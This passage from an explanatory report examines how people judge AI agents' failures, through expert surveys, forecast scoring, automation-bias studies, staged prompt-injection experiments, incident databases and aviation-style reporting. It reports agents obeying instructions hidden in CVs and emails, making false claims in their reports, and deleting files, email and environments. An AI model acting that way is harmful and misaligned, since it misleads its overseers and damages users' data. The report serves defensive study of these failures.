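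The two groups largely agreed on which developments were more likely than others, with a correlation of 0.73. But the public thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control than the academics did. On a scale from −100 to +100, the public rated the average risk at 35 and the academics rated it at 19. The academics also gave risk less weight when they judged whether a development would be good or bad overall.

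The ten years have not passed, so it is not yet known whether the public or the academics are right. The academics know more about how AI works, but they have also chosen careers in it, which may affect their views. A survey of people who study AI risks could easily have found a different gap. In Field's sample, safety researchers were much less likely than other specialists to say that the dangers are overstated.

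The largest recent survey of people who study AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which participants give anonymous judgements over several rounds and may revise them after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. The study covered 24 kinds of risk and ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts, who rated the severity of the risks in their own areas and estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2030.

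The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. They put the chance at 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or cyber attack, and 21 per cent for people's use of AI in weapons and cyber attacks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12 per cent.

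These numbers are less extreme than they sound, because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina's cost exceeded the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments with estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but at least one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths. They describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

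The study also asked every expert to choose the three risks that worried them most. The combined risk of over-reliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth on that list but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may come to mind more easily, or that the severity scale missed something the experts cared about. In nearly every interview, security staff rated over-reliance the highest of five risks, perhaps for similar reasons.

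Officers and engineers can learn from the Delphi study which large-scale harms worry specialists, but they cannot use it to check most of their beliefs about agents, because it groups risks mainly by subject and consequences. If an agent deleted a company's files, the incident could count as a safety failure, a security weakness or over-reliance, depending on why it happened and who failed to notice.

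### Scoring predictions

Specialists' opinions are a poor substitute for the truth, so a better test is to ask people for probabilities and wait for the outcomes. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

*B = (1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²*

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *pᵢ* is the probability a person gave to event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

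Suppose a company tries out four agents for a month and asks three employees how likely each agent is to exceed its permissions. Only agent D exceeds them.

| Employee | Agents A, B and C | Agent D | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security manager | 90% each | 90% | 0.61 |
| Engineer | 25% each | 25% | 0.19 |
| Administrator | 10% each | 70% | 0.03 |

The security manager's score is (3 × 0.9² + 0.1²) ÷ 4, or 0.61. The manager was right about agent D, but three false alarms made the score much worse. The engineer's estimates were perfectly calibrated, since one agent in four did exceed its permissions, but they were no help in choosing which agent to watch. The administrator did best by telling the agents apart. Four predictions are far too few to conclude that the administrator is a better forecaster, because one lucky guess could produce the same result.

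The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get useful predictions from experts, has scored forecasts about AI. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Eighty were experts, many of them in fields other than AI, such as nuclear weapons and disease. The other 89 were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, most of whom had no specialist training in AI.

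Experts gave a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent, that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It happened in July 2025, so their forecasts had Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress on several other tests.

On the questions resolved by then, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters. People who predicted the near future well did not share a particular view of the long-term danger. This is some evidence that careful forecasters without training in machine learning can do as well as specialists. However, superforecasters are an unusual group, and most of the questions had nothing to do with how agents fail.

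No published panel appears to have asked officers, security staff or engineers for probabilities of particular agent failures and then scored the answers. The Delphi estimates cannot be scored yet because their deadline is 2030, and judges may never agree on whether some of the less tangible catastrophes have occurred. Judges could much more easily determine whether an agent changed a file outside its assigned folder in a given month, if someone kept the log.

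## What improves the beliefs: use, training and incident review

Training on AI agents can make people's beliefs about them more confident, more cautious or more accurate, but an increase in one does not necessarily increase the others. Most studies of possible ways to improve these beliefs have measured confidence or caution, because measuring accuracy requires a known right answer.

Suppose an administrator reads 100 reports by coding agents, and 37 of them contain a false claim, which is the share Yang and colleagues found. The table shows how many reports the administrator might doubt before and after two imaginary courses.

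| | Doubts, of 37 false reports | Doubts, of 63 sound reports |
|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 10 (27%) | 17 (27%) |
| After a course that only alarms | 30 (81%) | 51 (81%) |
| After a course that teaches what to check | 30 (81%) | 17 (27%) |

Both courses triple the number of false reports the administrator catches, but after the alarming course the administrator is no better at telling false reports from sound ones. Researchers who count only the failures people notice cannot distinguish the two courses.

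### Familiarity with AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how familiarity with AI affects reliance on it. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

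Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's AI background, using how much they had heard about AI, their experience with programming and AI applications, and a short quiz. People with the least background changed their answer after the AI's suggestion about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a middling background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people rely on AI too much, and that more knowledge corrects this.

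However, changing an answer could be the right choice. The suggestions were right in about half the rounds, and participants needed help, since they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds. Someone who rarely changed an answer may have shown good judgement or stubbornness.

A separate result is better evidence about accuracy. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly in practice, and examined their changes of answer that either corrected a mistake or introduced one. The share that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent for people with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. Random changes would have produced a share of about half, so people with more background were better at recognising good advice.

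Nobody in the experiment received training, so the people who knew more about AI may have done better for other reasons. Few participants knew a lot about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 got full marks on the quiz. They were also members of the public, and West Point cadets have proved less prone to over-reliance. Judging one suggestion about one picture is much simpler than supervising an agent for an afternoon.

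Using AI seems to affect people's approval of it more than knowing about it does. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. In the 2020 survey, people with a high combined score for AI use and knowledge were more likely than those with a low score to support self-driving vehicles (by 9 per cent), autonomous surgery (10 per cent) and autonomous cyber defence (6 per cent). The score had no clear relationship with support for autonomous weapons. Most of the effect came from people's reports of using AI. Their answers to the knowledge questions did not predict support for any of the four technologies, although the questions may have been too hard.

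Support was also higher among people who were used to handing over the task. More than 60 per cent of those who had used a ride-hailing app supported self-driving vehicles, compared with 42 per cent of those who had not. Yet people learn nothing about how a self-driving car fails by riding with a human driver. Officers and managers, who delegate as part of their job, may likewise feel comfortable with an agent before they know anything about its mistakes.

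### Experience with failing agents

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to complete with an agent, such as choosing a candidate from a set of CVs or answering email. Each person did three of nine tasks, and in every task the researchers had tampered with something the agent read, remembered or used. In the hiring task, for example, a hidden instruction in one CV changed the agent's ranking. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual, and the researchers counted "unsure" as noticing.

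When participants had seen only a general warning at the start, they noticed problems 8.6 per cent of the time. The rate was 9.5 per cent among those who said they had come across AI errors before, or might have, and 5.0 per cent among those who said they had not. People with such experience also trusted AI less and said they checked its work more. People who felt sure they could spot problems noticed them about as often as everyone else.

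The evidence that good experience makes people careless comes mainly from participants' comments. One teacher had thought that AI output needed checking two or three times, "but this was just fine". The researchers had attacked every task, so the teacher was probably describing a failure they had missed. People who missed an attack often reported trusting agents more afterwards. An undetected failure feels the same as success, so experience can correct a belief only if people find out when the agent has failed.

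The link between earlier AI errors and noticing attacks is weaker than it looks, because suspicious people may both remember more errors and notice more attacks. Every task had been tampered with, so someone who suspected everything would have got a perfect score, as with the alarming course. Li and colleagues also conclude that technical experts did worse than other users, but the overall gaps were only about three or four percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

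The evidence on warnings is stronger because the researchers assigned them at random. The share of people who noticed something rose from 8.6 per cent with the opening notice to 20 per cent with a reminder beside every response, and to 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted the work. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for these groups, so the exact rates are uncertain. The alert helped most when checking was easy. The rate rose from 6.3 to 40 per cent for a cover letter, but only from 7.9 to 15 per cent for a travel booking. The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so it showed people where to look. They may not have become any better at judging an agent without it.

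Li and colleagues suggest using such staged attacks as a "security flight simulator". Among people who noticed an attack with the reminders or alerts, more than 90 per cent said they would be more cautious in future, but the researchers did not check whether anyone was more careful a month later. Airlines test pilots again after simulator training, and a course on agents would need a similar test that includes some tasks in which nothing is wrong.

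### Reviewing past incidents

Most practitioners will never see an agent delete a live database, but they can read about one that did. The RiskLens system searches the AIAAIC collection for incidents relevant to a new AI product. For a digital wallet, it found a case in which users of the chatbot service Character.AI could see other people's private conversations. The products have little in common, but a wallet could similarly show one customer's receipts to another.

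The main skill that incident review could teach is comparing the agent that failed with one's own. The Replit deletion is highly relevant to an administrator whose patching agent can reach live data, and much less so to one whose agent can't.

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) tested the RiskLens system with 21 people, including graduate students and researchers, who had all recently used AI. Each participant chose or invented a product and drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks. They then explored the incidents RiskLens recommended and revised the diagram if their approach had changed. They rated their plans before and after on 11 qualities, such as completeness, clarity and their own confidence.

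All 11 ratings rose. One participant added ethical and governance concerns to a diagram of technical risks, and another turned a diagram listing risks into a procedure for ranking and reducing them. A third said an earlier judgement had been "just like a gut feeling" until they found reasons for it in the sources. Participants agreed more strongly that they now considered a broader range of risks (an average of 4.24) than that they had become better at setting priorities (3.52). This would be expected, because reading about incidents can add risks to a list without showing which are most common.

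All the ratings were self-ratings, and no independent judge assessed whether the revised plans were better. There was also no comparison group, and people who spend up to two hours thinking about a product's risks may well draw a fuller diagram without reading about any incidents. RiskLens also showed AI-written scenarios and suggested precautions, so Tang, Zhang and Huang cannot separate the effect of the incidents from that of this other material. Even if participants did consider more risks, that would not show they had become better at predicting which ones would occur.

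Teachers have tried something similar with the AI Incident Database. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) reports a study of a graduate class at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student looked through ten incidents and analysed one, working out who was responsible, who was harmed and what happened afterwards. Teams then searched for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) counts this among only a handful of cases in which people have used incident data for wider learning.

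Thirty students answered questionnaires both before and after the class. Two-thirds said that the database had made them more motivated to take the course, and none said it had made them less motivated. After the class, more students chose safety or accountability as the most urgent value in the use of AI, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency.

Feffer and colleagues suspect that the shift reflects the many accidents involving self-driving vehicles in the database. A class that read only vulnerability disclosures might have become more worried about attackers. The students said they now had a better sense of the scale of AI harms, although they could not learn from the database how common such harms are.

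What students learned also seemed to depend on what they already knew. Five of the ten with earlier training in AI ethics chose accountability afterwards, compared with one of the twenty without it. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that people interpret the same incident through their own training. An officer, a security analyst and an engineer reading the same report could each point out a cause the others had missed. The class had no comparison group. Two of the three researchers also helped to teach it, so students may have felt some pressure to report a benefit.

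### Exercises

HAIWIRE is a tabletop exercise in which a team talks through an imagined AI failure. Players draw an incident at random, then a series of complications, and plan a response to each. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the game, but an AI model replaced the human players in the paper's trial, so the results don't show what people learn from it.

Other work on exercises has a similar gap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from Intelligence Rising, a game in which players make decisions about the development and politics of advanced AI, but leaves the game's effect on players to a later publication. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024), a review of earlier studies, found only three papers on assessing participants.

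No published wargame or attack exercise appears to have measured what participants believed about AI agents' failures before and after taking part. The closest evidence comes from a public talk at Harvard, where Kestin and Soares asked the same questions twice. They recorded a change in estimates of extinction risk, but nobody knows the true risk, so the result can't show whether the estimates became more accurate.

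Exercises might still improve performance in ways that are easy to measure. A team could practise stopping an agent that is deleting email while an observer times how long they take to cut off its access. The Meta director who sent messages from her phone while her agent kept deleting email would probably have learned in such an exercise that she needed another way to stop it. That would have corrected an important belief about one agent, even if it didn't improve her general understanding of AI.

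### What aviation reporting adds

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after a misunderstanding about what air traffic control had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

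NASA has run an incident reporting system for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report near misses and their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. When several people report the same event, NASA's analysts combine their accounts into one record, which prevents double counting and can put a pilot's account next to a controller's.

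Near misses would be especially useful for learning about AI agents, because public incident collections contain few cases in which a safeguard worked. If a permission setting stops an agent from deleting a live database, the people who run the agent learn that it attempts such things and that the setting works.

Accident investigators also look beyond the last mistake. Ezell and colleagues describe a classification used in aviation that sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, supervision, and the organisation. In the Amazon Kiro outage, the act was deleting an environment, and one of the conditions was the access that Kiro had inherited from an engineer. Readers who learn only about the deletion may conclude that agents are destructive, but if they also learn about the inherited access, they can check for it on their own network.

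Nobody can tell how much these reports improved pilots' beliefs. Flying became much safer in the following decades, but the FAA also required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and aircraft and training improved. The case for copying the system depends mostly on the quality of the information it produces.

### What an agent incident report would need

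Suppose the patching agent reports 400 updated laptops when only 310 have the patch. The model may have ignored a correct count from the installer. The harness may have cut off the end of the installer's message before the model received it. Or the installer may have wrongly reported success on 90 laptops that were switched off. In a news story, all three would look like an agent making a false claim, but the first calls for an independent count, the second for a repair to the harness, and the third for a repair to the installer.

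Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators should have three kinds of information to distinguish such causes:

- Activity logs: everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including instructions, web pages, tool results and any written reasoning.
- System details: the exact version of the model, its settings, how its developers trained it, and what they had recently changed.
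- Tool details: which tools the agent had, what they allowed it to do, how it got access and what errors they returned.

Published reports would contain a redacted version, and the companies would keep the rest in case investigators asked for it. Investigators with the same model version and settings could also try to reproduce the failure.

According to Ezell and colleagues, the public accounts of EchoLeak do not explain why Microsoft's assistant obeyed an instruction hidden in an email. The assistant may have failed to distinguish the attacker's text from the user's request, or it may have identified the text as malicious and complied anyway. To judge whether the repair dealt with the cause, outsiders would need the logs and details of Microsoft's defences before and after the repair.

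Even full logs would leave some doubt, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions. The framework is a proposal, and Ezell and colleagues did not test whether two investigators using it would agree on a cause, or whether practitioners who read the resulting reports would make better predictions.

### Cost, secrecy and liability

Complete logs of long runs take up a lot of storage, and companies have reasons to delete them. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers have nothing stored. A customer who discovered a false report two months after the event could therefore find the evidence gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for a limited period by default, and longer for agents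 that do riskier work, such as handling money.

Confidentiality is harder to deal with. An agent's log may contain private email, passwords or military plans, and removing these can also remove the explanation for the failure. In a case like EchoLeak, the email itself is the main evidence. Companies could let a few trusted investigators see the full log, but other practitioners would then have to accept the investigators' conclusions without seeing the evidence. Regulators may also lack the expertise to analyse it.

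A company that carefully documents its agent's mistake may also be creating evidence for someone who wants to sue it. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability can discourage full reporting. Aviation's solution would only partly carry over, because the FAA can waive its own penalties but not an injured customer's right to sue. The European Union's AI Act instead requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which will leave out most near misses.

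An organisation could avoid many of these difficulties by reviewing its own agents' logs internally, and could also calculate a failure rate for its own work. But it and other organisations would learn nothing from each other's failures, just as United's warning in 1974 never reached the TWA crew.
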